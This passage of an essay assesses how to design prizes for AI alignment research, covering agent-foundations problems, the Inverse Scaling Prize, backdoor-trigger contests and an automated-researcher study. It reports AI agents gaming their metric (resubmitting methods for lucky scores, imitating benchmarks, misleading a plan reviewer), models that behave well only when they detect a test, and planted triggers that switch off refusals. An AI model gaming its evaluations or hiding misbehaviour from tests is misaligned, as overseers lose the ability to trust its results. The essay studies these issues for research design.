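One weakness of the contest is the order in which ARC plans to read the write-ups. ARC says it will probably start with the highest-scoring entries, which in the first phase were mostly the sampling methods it is less interested in. The cosmology-inspired estimator scored worse than plain sampling, so it could be among the last ones read. ARC could instead sort the entries by how much each improves on the best earlier method of its own kind, and read the mechanistic ones first.

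The division of the prize money is also odd. ARC awards four-fifths of it by score, although its purpose is to find ideas that carry over to trained networks. A larger prize for ideas would have made that purpose clearer to entrants, who could still have used the scores to show that an idea worked. But the contest would then have relied more on ARC's opinion, with all the drawbacks of a judged contest.

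ARC could hardly have avoided this by requiring methods to be "mechanistic". Cumulant propagation, like sampling, multiplies long lists of numbers by the weight matrices, and a contestant could carry 66,048 sample points through the layers and describe them as a summary of the distribution. An expert could usually tell the difference by reading the code, but ARC could not have automated that check in a scoring program.

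The results were originally due on 1 October, but after the extensions a participant wrote in the forum that the winners would be announced on 15 November. AIcrowd has promised a report with the final ranking, comparisons with baseline methods and a classification of the entries. A non-exhaustive search of the web and the news found neither the final results nor the report. ARC chose the dimensions of the second phase to help mechanistic methods, so another win for sampling would be stronger evidence against its bet than the first was. The most informative detail will therefore be whether the best entries in that phase run the network on sample inputs at all.

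## Agent-foundations problems as prize targets

ARC had to decide how heavily to count each computer operation before it could score its contest. A sponsor who picks a problem from agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents, can usually skip this kind of preparation. Agents in this field are mathematical objects, such as programs that read other programs or functions from observations to probabilities. The question of whether such an agent exists, or can have two properties at once, is therefore already close to a formal statement. Other mathematicians can check the answer without running an experiment.

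Agent-foundations problems can be stated exactly because they leave out whatever is hard to define about real systems. A sponsor therefore has to ask how much of the original worry each problem still addresses.

### The Löbian obstacle

In a 2013 paper for MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff asked how an AI agent that can write a more capable replacement for itself could be confident that the replacement was safe. In a simplified version of their model, the agent takes an action only if it can prove that the action is safe, using a formal theory T such as the standard axioms of arithmetic. The replacement follows the same rule with the same theory.

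The agent can't check the successor's actions one by one, because it doesn't know what a more capable system will think of doing. It needs a general argument:

1. The successor takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. If T proves that an action is safe, then it is safe.
3. Therefore, whatever the successor does is safe.

The agent has to prove the second step inside T. A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 prevents this, even though the agent already relies on T for its own decisions. The theorem is that if T proves the sentence "if T proves P, then P", then T also proves P. Let P be "releasing the virus is safe". If the agent could prove the second step for every action, it could prove it for this one, and T would then prove that releasing the virus is safe.

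Löb's proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself: "if T proves L, then P". Assume that T proves "if T proves P, then P". The argument then runs as follows:

- Working inside T, suppose that T proves L. Then T also proves that it proves L, because checking a proof is mechanical. L and this fact together give P, so T proves P. By the assumption, P is true.
- This reasoning is itself a proof in T of "if T proves L, then P", which is the sentence L.
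- So T proves L. It can also confirm that it has done so, and therefore proves P.

The agent can get around the theorem by using a stronger theory than its successor. For example, an agent that uses T plus an axiom that everything T proves is true can trust a successor that uses T. But that successor can only trust one with a weaker theory, so the theory gets weaker with each generation, even though the agent builds successors to become more capable.

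A prize for an agent that fully trusts an equal successor in this strict sense would be impossible to win, because Löb's theorem rules out such an agent. Looser versions also have problems, because some theories that allow more self-trust lead to what MIRI's researchers called the procrastination paradox. In this paradox, an agent has to press a button once, on any day. Each day it proves that tomorrow's agent will make sure the button gets pressed, so it waits, and the button is never pressed. This agent would still qualify for a prize whose formal statement required only trust.

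Replacing proof with probability helps more. In 2016 Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before proving or disproving them. A reasoner that uses it trusts its own future estimates in a precise sense. But these guarantees hold only in the long run, and they concern beliefs, so they don't show how to build an agent that acts safely.

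### Garrabrant's topological question

In *Formal Open Problem in Decision Theory* (2017), Scott Garrabrant considered agents that observe each other. The post reappeared in 2018, when the AI Alignment Forum opened. Each agent sees one other agent and then chooses between two actions. Its policy is a function that gives, for each agent it might see, the probability (from 0 to 1) that it takes the first action.

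Garrabrant wanted small changes in an agent to make only small changes in its policy. He also wanted the collection of agents to be rich enough that some agent follows each possible continuous policy. The question is whether there is a topological space X, meaning a set with a notion of nearness, and a continuous map

s: X → [0,1]ˣ

that reaches every element of [0,1]ˣ, the space of continuous functions from X to the interval [0,1].

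This sounds impossible, because Cantor proved that no set can be mapped onto the set of all yes-or-no functions on it. For example, if agents can only answer yes or no, an agent with the policy "do the opposite of what the other agent would do if it met itself" contradicts itself when it meets its own copy. If agents can randomise, it takes each action with probability 1/2 and there is no contradiction.

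The general argument replaces "the opposite" with any continuous function f from [0,1] to itself. Let s(a)(b) be the probability that agent a takes the first action on meeting agent b. The policy q(a) = f(s(a)(a)) is continuous, so some agent a* follows it. When a* meets itself,

s(a*)(a*) = f(s(a*)(a*)),

so f leaves this probability unchanged. This is a case of Lawvere's fixed-point theorem, which also underlies Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which game theorists use to prove that equilibria exist, independently guarantees that every such f has a fixed point, so the argument finds no contradiction. If the space existed, mathematicians could derive the one-dimensional Brouwer theorem from Lawvere's. The answer is no if a circle replaces the interval, because a quarter turn moves every point.

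Researchers soon ruled out other cases. Sam Eisenstat showed that s can't have a continuous inverse, and Stuart Armstrong, who at first thought he had a solution, ruled out finite and countable unions of manifolds. Rupert McCallum submitted a positive answer to a journal before a reader pointed out that it used two different topologies on the same set. In *Brouwer Fixed Point Theorem as a Corollary of Lawvere* (2020), McCallum kept that answer as a weaker positive result. He also claimed to prove from the standard axioms of mathematics that the space Garrabrant asked for does not exist, provided the function space has the usual topology for this kind of argument.

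That is the best answer available, but an adjudicator should hesitate to pay for it. The proof is about a paragraph long, uses advanced set theory, and includes the claim that "there should be no difficulty" at a crucial point. *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* (2025) mentions the obstruction but does not reproduce the proofs.

The answer also depends on the mathematical setting. *The Countable Reals* (2024) describes a universe with different logical rules, in which the natural numbers can be mapped onto all infinite sequences of points in the interval. The counterpart of Garrabrant's question has a positive answer there, and Brouwer's theorem follows from Lawvere's in a few lines. Garrabrant posed a stronger version later in 2017, which requires s to agree somewhere with every other continuous map from X to [0,1]ˣ.

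One reader doubted that continuity suits the decision problem. In the game of matching pennies, one player wins if both coins show the same side. That player should always play tails if the opponent plays heads 49% of the time, and always play heads if the opponent plays heads 51% of the time. A continuous policy can't switch that abruptly, so Garrabrant's agents can't play one of the simplest games perfectly.

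### The natural-latents bounty

Wentworth and Lorell, two independent alignment researchers, study when different minds can share concepts. The AXRP podcast episode *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022) presents this question as part of Wentworth's plan for understanding agency. In *Natural Latents* (2025), Wentworth and Lorell imagine two agents that make the same predictions but explain them with different hidden variables, called latents. They give conditions under which one agent can express its latents in terms of the other's. A person trying to read an AI model's internal state faces a similar translation problem.

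The conditions concern two observations, X₁ and X₂, and a latent Λ. In the "stochastic" version, all three of these quantities must be at most ε:

- I(X₁; X₂ | Λ), the information the observations still give about each other once Λ is known;
- I(Λ; X₂ | X₁), what X₂ adds about Λ once X₁ is known;
- I(Λ; X₁ | X₂), what X₁ adds about Λ once X₂ is known.

The "deterministic" version replaces the last two with H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂), the uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing one observation. For example, let X₁ and X₂ be two clear photographs of the same animal, and let Λ be its species. If we add a fair coin toss to Λ, the stochastic conditions still hold because the toss is independent of the photographs. The deterministic conditions each fail by one bit, but hold again if we remove the toss.

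Noise is harder to remove when the conditions hold only approximately. Suppose Λ is the exact bias of a coin, and the observations are two batches of 200 tosses. Either batch determines the bias only roughly. Rounding the bias makes it easier to determine from one batch, but the rounded value no longer explains everything the batches have in common. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that a deterministic latent nearly as good as the stochastic one always exists. In April 2025 they offered $500 for a proof. They would accept an error of 2ε or 3ε and use their judgement about anything much larger.

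Four months later they closed the bounty with a proof of their own, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, where ∃ means "there exists". Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen went through the proof hoping to improve its bound, and after about 20 hours they found a step that fails (*Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, 2026). Later counterexamples showed that its error has no limit.

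They could not repair the proof, but their numerical searches suggested that the conjecture was true. The searches compared the total errors of deterministic and stochastic latents. For example, two random bits that agree 89% of the time share 0.5 bits of information. A deterministic latent that never varies leaves all of that information unexplained, so its total error is 0.5 bits. One that copies the first bit explains all of it, but knowing the second bit still leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty about the latent, so its total error is also 0.5 bits. Across all the pairs they searched, the best deterministic latent had at most about 1.82 times the total error of the best stochastic one.

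In August 2026 Lorell published a Lean proof that the best deterministic latent's total error is at most 1,771 times that of any stochastic latent. He had produced it with language models over about a month. Others, also with AI help, reduced the constant to 96, and one of them showed that it can't be below 1.948, slightly above what the earlier searches had found. Another researcher had formalised the conjecture independently, without AI, and confirmed that Lorell's proof settles that version too, which is a good check against a misstated theorem.

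It isn't clear that this result would have won the $500. The bounty limited each error separately, while the theorem bounds their sum. If all three stochastic errors are at most ε, they total at most 3ε, so the theorem with a constant of 96 guarantees only that the deterministic errors total at most 288ε. Even with the smallest possible constant, this argument couldn't guarantee a bound better than about 5.8ε. The outcome would have depended on the bounty's informal allowance for larger bounds.

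Some other versions of the conjecture are false. One contributor's version required a deterministic latent that explains at least as much of the shared information as the stochastic one, with error on the other conditions larger by at most a constant factor. A reader used an AI model to produce a counterexample, which the contributor accepted. Wentworth and Lorell had also offered $500 in May 2025 for a stronger conjecture about shared information, and a reader sketched a counterexample to its exact wording.

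The sponsors got a proof of the theorem, but not yet the understanding they hoped it would bring. Lorell found the proof too ugly to write out in prose and wants a simpler one with a constant closer to 2.

### Problems that start with a missing definition

Some agent-foundations problems are not ready for a formal prize. *Abstract open problems in AI alignment, v.0.1* (Andrew Critch, 2016) lists two problems for mathematicians and computer scientists. Critch does not argue for their relevance because he thought people mostly choose problems they find intrinsically interesting.

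One problem is how an algorithm should determine which quantities it controls. Critch illustrates it with a game that has access to the agent's source code and searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that the agent will output 1. If the game finds one, it sets A to 1,000,000; otherwise, it sets A to 0. The agent then receives A if it outputs 1, or A + 1,000 if it outputs 2.

An agent that treats A as fixed will output 2 and receive 1,000, while one that also regards the proof search as under its control will output 1 and receive 1,000,000, if the search is long enough. But Critch doesn't know what general rule would lead an agent to do this. The rule should probably cover partial control, for example when the game runs a slightly altered copy of the agent.

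Critch's other problem is to find a way to manage beliefs and decisions with exactly 1 GB of memory, a 1 GHz processor and 1 TB of disk space, using a method that people can prove things about. He rules out the trivial solution of using a far larger computer to search for the best program to run on the small one. Solving either problem still requires finding a definition, so a sponsor could only use them in a judged contest.

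Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda is more mathematically developed. Its goal is a rigorous theory of agents that learn, including agents in environments too complex for them to model exactly. Mowshowitz and Slepnev gave her $7,500 in the third round of the AI Alignment Prize for the essay that set out the agenda. In the fourth round, Abram Demski and Garrabrant received the same amount for *Embedded Agency*, a series on agents that are part of the world they reason about.

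ALTER later offered a $50,000 prize for work on the agenda. An entry had to address one of eight topics and contain either a difficult new theorem or an unexpected new definition with several natural properties. Four judges would each give each of three finalists up to 4 points, and an entry needed at least 12 of the 16 possible points to win. ALTER kept the contest open for more than a year and received one submission, which it judged did not merit the prize.

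The natural-latents bounty offered a hundredth of that sum and attracted far more work, probably partly because its definitions fit on half a page. Someone entering ALTER's contest might first have to learn infra-Bayesianism, a theory in which agents reason with sets of probability distributions. One reader of the contest announcement wrote that they were far from good enough to contribute. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because much of the work on natural latents was done in 2026 with AI systems that entrants in 2023 didn't have.

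### The main problems on the four criteria

| | Löbian obstacle | Garrabrant's question | Natural-latents conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tractability | Strict version impossible; partial answers to weaker ones | Claimed negative answer after three years, without published confirmation | Proved in 16 months, with a large constant |
| Stability | Poor: depends on what counts as trust | Exact wording, but the answer changes with the setting | True for total error, false for a close variant |
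| Closeness | Low: real systems don't act on proofs | Very low: needs continuous policies and an unusual space of agents | Low to moderate: needs trained models to use such latents |
| Resistance to trivial solutions | Poor: an agent that procrastinates forever may qualify | Good: several serious attempts failed | Good if the constant must be small, poor if a large ε is allowed |

The natural-latents conjecture would have made the best prize if the sponsors had specified the largest acceptable constant and whether it applied to each error or to the total. Either answer to Garrabrant's question would also be easy to judge in principle, but would leave most of the work of applying it to AI undone.

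### Why study agents with unlimited computing power

Defenders of the field accept that its agents are unrealistic. They argue that if a problem remains even with unlimited computing power, people don't yet understand it well enough. Researchers at MIRI have often used chess as a comparison. In 1950, Claude Shannon explained how a computer could, in principle, play perfectly by examining every possible continuation. No computer could do this in practice, but programmers knew what they were approximating, and in 1997 a machine beat the world champion. Nobody can yet write the equivalent program for an agent that reliably does what people intend, even for an infinitely fast computer.

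The Löbian obstacle fits this argument well. An agent with unlimited time can search through more proofs, but the proof it needs doesn't exist.

Critch also argues that if people can prove things about how a very capable system will behave before they build it, they will depend less on experiments, where something could go wrong each time. This is a good reason to want theory, but it applies only to theorems whose assumptions the finished system meets.

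The historical examples are weaker. *Open Problems*, an early forum post calling for public lists of problems in AI safety, says that Einstein's 1905 papers took up three problems Henri Poincaré had stated. But all three came from physics, and two concerned observed phenomena (light knocking electrons off metal and pollen grains moving about in water). The example therefore supports stating problems clearly, but not favouring idealised problems over empirical ones. Theory has also followed practice, as when engineers built steam engines for a century before physicists worked out thermodynamics.

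### The objections and the replies

In 2016 Open Philanthropy asked its technical advisers and several outside academics to review MIRI's recent papers. It concluded that MIRI had made fairly limited progress on agent foundations and that the research had little potential to reduce AI risk compared with other work it might fund. It compared the reviewed papers to what a bright graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. It still gave MIRI $500,000, partly because of MIRI's wider role in the field.

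Later critics questioned whether a theory of ideal agents would apply to real ones. Daniel Dewey, who worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy, argued in 2017 that people might not be able to understand early advanced systems in the terms MIRI was using. In 2018 Richard Ngo, then a student of AI safety, doubted that intelligence has a simple, exact theory like the one for momentum. He thought it might be more like fitness in biology, which is a useful idea but depends on many details of each organism and its surroundings.

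If Ngo is right, even a correct theorem about ideal agents may be of little use for understanding a trained network. The results may also not affect any decisions. AI companies decide whether to deploy a new model mainly by testing it, and none requires the old model to prove the new one safe in formal arithmetic. Solving the Löbian obstacle wouldn't change how companies make that decision, and answering Garrabrant's question would mainly affect what a few mathematicians try next.

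In 2017, after its review, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, citing among other things a leading machine learning researcher's very positive assessment of logical induction. One good result doesn't show that the whole programme is relevant, but it makes the review's comparison with an unsupervised student less convincing.

Defenders also point out that a theorem can apply to a trained network without resembling one. Snyder's impossibility result on the shutdown problem covers any agent that meets his two requirements, however its developers built it. Some defenders expect AI systems to move closer to the ideal as they become more capable. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that a system able to modify itself would have reason to remove inconsistencies in its own preferences. But this expectation is a prediction about future systems, so relying on it adds another linking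 assumption.

Another reply is that the field aims to remove confusion, and nobody can predict which decision a clearer idea will change. This may well be true of research in general, but it is a better argument for grants than for prizes, because grant-funded research can change direction partway through. Time is also a concern. In 2024 MIRI shifted mainly to policy and public communication because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time.

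### Two meanings of "toy"

Critics and defenders both call these toy problems but mean different things by it. Shannon's perfect chess program was a toy in the sense that it ignored limits on computing power, and when programmers took those limits into account, they still had the same game and the same goal. A problem is a toy in the damaging sense if its difficulty comes from the simplification, so that the problem disappears or becomes a different one in a more realistic version.

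A sponsor can often tell whether a problem comes from a model's simplifications by restoring what the model leaves out, one piece at a time. Limiting the agent's computing power doesn't remove the Löbian obstacle. Letting the agent act on high probability rather than only on proof, as any real system must, removes much of it. The remaining question is how far such an agent should trust its successor's estimates, and a prize on that question would be closer to the threat model than one on formal proof.

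Garrabrant's question is a worse prize target because it assumes a continuous space of agents. Real agents are programs, and changing one character of a program can reverse its decision, so programs don't form such a space. If programs replace the continuous space, the problem becomes which programs can predict one another, and researchers already have other tools for that. A 2018 forum post proposed reflective oracles, which let randomised programs reason about each other, as a solution to Garrabrant's problem.

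The natural-latents conjecture initially covered only two observations. This simplification was useful, since one contributor has now proved a bound in Lean for any number of observations, although the bound grows with that number. Wentworth and Lorell expected the result to be a foundation for nearly all their later work on natural latents, but a contributor who had used many AI tokens on the problem didn't think it was particularly important to the wider programme.

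The next test of its relevance has to be empirical. Wentworth and Lorell suggest searching data for three variables, each of which accounts for what the other two share, which would indicate a stochastic natural latent. Someone could run the same search on the internal variables of a trained network.

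## Empirical alignment questions as prize targets

An empirical alignment question is a question about the behaviour or internals of trained AI systems that researchers settle by experiment, for example by searching for natural latents inside a trained network. The result could depend on which system the researchers choose and how they measure what they find, so a sponsor who offers a prize for the answer has to fix those choices in the formal statement.

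### From an experiment to a winning condition

Suppose a sponsor wants chatbots to stop agreeing with users who are wrong, a fault that researchers call sycophancy. It could offer a prize for a training method that reduces the fault, but the formal statement would need at least four ingredients:

- a fixed model or a known distribution of models, so that entrants can't pick one that is easy to correct;
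- a metric, such as how often the model abandons a correct answer when a user objects;
- hidden tests, like the secret photographs in the image problem;
- a baseline, here the scores of the untreated model and of simple remedies.

Sponsors easily neglect the baseline. If the model abandons 40% of its correct answers, and a one-line instruction to stand firm reduces this to 25%, a sponsor who set the winning threshold at 30% would pay $1 million for that instruction.

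ARC's contest, which lies between theory and experiment, met the first requirement by drawing random networks from a known distribution. Trained language models make the third requirement harder to meet, because a published test may end up in the next model's training data. The K Prize, a $1 million coding contest unrelated to alignment, deals with this by creating its test set only after entries close. *K Prize round one closed; what's next* (Konwinski, 2025) reports that 616 teams entered the first round before the organisers began collecting the questions. A sponsor can also keep the model used for final scoring secret. *The Poisoned Chalice of LLM Evaluation Report* (Katzy, Popescu and Al-Kaswan, 2026) describes a contest on detecting whether a language model saw particular code in training, with a final evaluation on a held-out model and dataset.

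### The Inverse Scaling Prize

The organisers of the Inverse Scaling Prize, which ran from 2022 to 2023, also used models that entrants couldn't test. They wanted tasks on which language models get worse with more parameters, training data and compute. Most abilities improve with scale, so a task with the opposite trend might be an early sign of a failure that would grow in later models.

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a prize contest in which each entrant submitted a task with at least 300 test examples, graphs of how GPT-3 models of different sizes did on them, and an argument for the task's importance. One winning task redefines π as 462 and asks questions that depend on the new value. Larger models did worse on it, probably because they relied more on what they had learned in training.

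An entrant could make better models score worse on any easy true-or-false quiz by swapping the labels. The organisers therefore had people answer at least 50 examples from each winning task, and their answers matched the entrants' labels 98% to 100% of the time. The organisers also ran the tasks on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, in case an entrant had picked examples that suited the quirks of GPT-3.

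A program could measure the trend, but the organisers judged how strong and important each result was. They received 50 entries in the first round and 49 in the second.

| Prize | Value | Available | Awarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grand | $100,000 | 1 | 0 |
| Second | $20,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Third | $5,000 | 10 | 11 |

They thus paid $55,000 of a possible $250,000, because no entry met their criteria for the larger prizes.

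Some of the winning trends then reversed. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that on six of the eleven tasks, performance fell with model size at first, then recovered in larger models. With a single worked example in the prompt, none of the eleven still showed a steady decline. By contrast, on a prompt injection task, where a model has to ignore instructions hidden in its input, models improved with size and then got worse.

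The truth of an empirical statement can change while its wording stays the same. Suppose three models of increasing size score 70%, 60% and 50% on a task. "Larger models do worse on this task" is a fair description until someone trains a fourth, larger model that scores 80%. A sponsor can prevent this by naming the three models in the formal statement, which will then stay true. But the sponsor wanted a warning about future models, and to get one it now needs a linking assumption that the trend will continue, which could still prove false.

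The small prizes limited what the organisers paid for trends that didn't last. The reversals were also useful, since they showed that even the direction of a trend in small models may not hold in larger ones. Researchers have kept looking for such tasks. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) presents some on which models do worse when they use more computation to answer.

### Planted backdoors

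A sponsor can avoid having to predict future models by asking about something it planted in a particular model. Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024) describe such a contest in *Competition Report*. They trained five copies of a language model with 7 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests, and planted a different secret trigger in each, a string of characters that turned off the refusals. Entrants had to find a string for each model that made its answers as harmful as possible. A separate model scored the answers to 2,300 private questions, with lower scores for more harmful answers, and the lowest total won.

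| Strings added to the questions | Total score | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 0% |
| Third-placed entry | −20.4 | 65% |
| Second-placed entry | −29.7 | 84% |
| Winning entry | −33.4 | 91% |
| The planted triggers | −37.7 | 100% |

The two baselines make the result easy to interpret. None of the 12 valid entries did better overall than the planted triggers, although the best came close. For one of the five models, the winning team's string had a stronger effect than the planted trigger and did not overlap with it. The metric rightly counts that as a success, but a defender could not have used the string to learn what an attacker had planted.

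The two best teams also relied on an artefact of the contest. All five models started from the same base, so a word whose internal representation had changed unusually in one of them was probably part of that model's trigger. Rando and colleagues point out that a real defender is unlikely to have several such copies to compare. They had used five different triggers to encourage methods that would work on any trigger, but this gave entrants models to compare. They could have prevented this by starting each model from a different base.

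Entrants in that contest knew what the triggers did. In February 2026 Jane Street, a trading firm, set a harder puzzle in which entrants had to discover both the trigger and its effect. They got the full weights of three 671-billion-parameter models, and a small practice model, according to zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*. Jane Street's results, relayed in tushard's *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, show that about 15 people solved the practice model and three solved the first large one. Nobody fully solved the other two.

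The puzzle also shows how hard it is to say what counts as a trigger. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* quotes Jane Street's description of a trigger as "a specific way of prompting it that causes dramatically different behavior". tushard found that stating the year in a certain format made the first large model write a less secure login check. The effect survived reruns and disappeared when the wording changed slightly, but it wasn't the planted trigger. The trigger Jane Street planted in the practice model was the first 15 digits of π, but the model often responded to any mention of "pi". Training had produced a broader trigger than the organisers intended, so their answer key didn't fully describe the model.

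A sponsor can avoid such disputes by publishing the behaviour and scoring any input that produces it, as Rando and colleagues did. It should also choose triggers at random so that they are harder to guess. *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* describes studying the creators' interests, including their favourite bands, as essential, although it also presents the puzzle as solved, contrary to the official results. In the 2024 contest, one team guessed the missing parts of a trigger because it was an English phrase.

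### Interpretability prizes

Rando and colleagues received no entry that relied solely on mechanistic interpretability. Martian, an interpretability company, has offered $1 million for progress in this field. *Martian Interpretability Challenge* lists four weaknesses for researchers to address: explanations often fail outside the cases they came from, engineers seldom find them useful, they cover only part of what a model does, and the methods don't scale to the largest models. Martian prefers work on models that write code, because people can run a program and check whether it is correct.

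The money covers both grants and awards. Both depend on how much progress a paper could make on the four problems, so this is a judged contest. Applications were due on 1 February 2026, and it is unclear how much of the money Martian has awarded since.

Martian's most specific request is for better benchmarks. It wants a benchmark to contain a mechanism that its designers already know, and it wants researchers to compare their methods with simple alternatives as well as with other interpretability methods. The benchmark should also check that a method which changes a model doesn't damage behaviour that was already correct. These requirements would suit a formal statement well, so a good entry could become the formal statement of a later prize.

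Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, which opened in July 2026, has an exact winning condition. Each submitted program examines language models built for a mathematics competition and classifies them by whether they answer a problem robustly or rely on a misleading pattern. The program with the highest accuracy on a hidden test set wins. Entries closed on 25 October, and the organisers have scheduled a workshop for 11 December.

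The answer key is again limited by the organisers' knowledge, because a model that passes all their checks counts as robust even if it relies on a pattern they didn't think to check for. Since the practice data cover every type of model in the test, a program might also do well by recognising particular models without examining how any of them reasons. The published rules describe the task in one passage as classifying a single model and in another as picking the robust model from a pair, which is easier because the program only has to rank the two.

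### Automated researchers and ten measured failures

The most ambitious attempt so far to turn alignment failures into scores comes from Anthropic. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested in August whether AI agents could find training methods that make other models behave better. They chose ten failures:

- sycophancy, deception, hallucination and concealing uncertainty;
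- social bias and privacy violations;
- power seeking and reward hacking, which means exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants;
- giving in to jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request, and to prompt injections.

For each failure, agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to improve a small model of 2 to 7 billion parameters on three to five benchmarks. On each benchmark, with scores from 0 to 1, they measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

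closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The overall score is the geometric mean of the fractions of the gap closed on each benchmark, so a very low result on one benchmark pulls the score down sharply. For example, a method that closes 50% of the gap on each of three benchmarks scores 50%. One that closes 90%, 90% and 2% has a higher ordinary average, 61%, but scores only 25%.

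The agents never saw the test questions, and a further benchmark was hidden from them altogether. Methods could not copy behaviour from a stronger model, and they were disqualified if they clearly reduced the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours, and each method had about 30 minutes of training on one processor.

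For all ten failures, the top method beat the untreated model on the hidden benchmark. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They mostly reduced the failures in longer simulated conversations too, which had played no part in selecting the methods.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours per idea. The team implemented all 30 ideas. On all seven failures, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. For three of the seven, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero.

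This is weaker evidence of the agents' superiority than it sounds, and Chen and colleagues do not treat it as a direct comparison. The researchers had one attempt and couldn't see its score, while the agents revised their methods after every result. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so part of it is luck. If all 150 methods had a true score of 20%, and the measured scores had random errors with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best would still appear to score about 28%. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods and people refine them.

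### The measured failures as prize problems

These ten targets already have a model, a metric, hidden tests and a baseline, so a sponsor would only have to add a winning score. They are tractable, perhaps too much so, since each agent cost about $4 an hour to run and five agents working for 48 hours cost at most $960, excluding training hardware. Here too, a sponsor should pay for an agent search first and offer a prize only for beating its result. There is room for improvement, since the full system closed between 23% and 29% of the gap in the sycophancy runs for which Chen and colleagues give figures.

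The problem's wording can stay fixed for years, but the sponsor may lose interest in the answer sooner. Developers will replace the small models, and Chen and colleagues note that benchmarks need revising for each model as the tasks become easier. A contest on a named model should probably last months. For a longer contest, the sponsor can promise to test the winning method on a model released after entries close, but it then can't know in advance how hard the problem will be.

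The main advantage of empirical questions is that they are close to the systems a sponsor cares about. A sponsor who pays for less deception in a language model doesn't have to assume that a theorem about ideal agents applies to it. The sponsor still has to assume that a method for a small model works on a large one, and there is some evidence for this. In a separate test, a Claude Sonnet 5 agent created about 2,400 training examples for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After training on them, that version scored 65% on a simulated audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. But an experiment on trained models can still be far from a threat model. For example, it is hard to name a serious accident that would result from a model refusing to accept that π is 462.

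The greatest weakness of empirical prize targets is that entrants can game the metric. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods their agents tried. In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In others, agents built training data that imitated a benchmark or misled the program that reviewed their plans. None of these became a reported result, but the team could read the agents' reasoning and code. A prize sponsor can demand an entrant's code but can't read the entrant's reasoning, and an entrant who could win $1 million has more reason to cheat than these agents did.

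Entrants can also exploit the rules without cheating. Chen and colleagues disqualified a method only if the modified model's 95% confidence interval on a capability test lay entirely below the original model's. If such a test had 100 questions, a model could drop from 60% to 45% and still pass, because the two intervals (about 50–70% and 35–55%) overlap. The sponsor needs a long test and a stated limit on how far the score may fall. A model that refuses every request resembling a dangerous one might also pass tests of mathematics and general knowledge, so in their runs on larger models, Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that made a model refuse more harmless requests.

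Using several different benchmarks gives some protection, since agents that optimised for only one didn't find methods that generalised, but it doesn't remove the problem. When Chen and colleagues required more novel methods for sycophancy, the new winner did at least as well on the benchmarks but worse in the simulated conversations. The sponsor should decide the prize on kinds of tests that entrants haven't been optimising for, and score each finalist several times with fresh questions so that nobody wins through one lucky run.

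### Questions that resist a winning condition

Better hidden tests don't help determine whether a model behaves well only because it detects a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real tasks but never when it recognises an evaluation. A training method could raise the model's score equally by making it more honest or by making it better at recognising evaluations. ARC's two reporters pose a similar difficulty, because they give the same answers wherever people can check them.

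A direct winning condition would compare the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use. The sponsor would need records of real use, which the company holds, and a reliable way to recognise misbehaviour in them. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that increased awareness of testing in their larger runs, but a measure of awareness may miss awareness that a model doesn't reveal. Their list of tools that researchers still have to build includes evaluations that a model can't easily recognise as tests.

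A sponsor could instead train some models to behave differently when they are being tested, and pay entrants to identify them. The sponsor would know which models it had trained this way, so it would have a better answer key than most of these contests do. But, as in the backdoor contests, it would have to assume that the planted behaviour resembles behaviour that arises on its own. A sponsor of a prize on goal misgeneralization would face a similar choice between a planted example and a natural one without an answer key.

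Other questions fail as prize targets because the adjudicator can't recognise a wrong answer. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) warns that automated research could produce a convincing case for a model's safety with critical errors that neither people nor agents notice. A panel that can't find such errors can't tell whether a case is correct, so it would end up rewarding the most persuasive one.

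Very rare failures are easy to define, but measuring how often they occur is expensive. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in a million conversations, an adjudicator would need about 3 million independent conversations without a failure. If a failure appears only after an agent has worked for days, each trial must run for days, and no sponsor can afford that many.

It is easier to design a prize problem around whether an improvement lasts. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their gains survive extensive further training on other tasks, which matters because developers often keep training a model after correcting a fault. A sponsor could take each finalist's model, train it further with a recipe kept secret until entries close, and run the hidden tests again. The winner would be the method whose model scored best after that training, provided the model also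 learned the new tasks about as well as an untreated one.

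## Whether formal prizes steer research toward toy problems

Contests on trained models are a partial answer to critics who say that formal prizes pull researchers away from the work that matters. The critics' argument runs as follows:

1. Only a problem with an exact statement can carry a formal prize.
2. In alignment, the problems with exact statements are mostly toy problems in agent foundations.
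3. Prizes mostly move researchers from other work and add few new ones.
4. The work those researchers leave is worth more than the work they take up.

Formal prizes therefore do harm.

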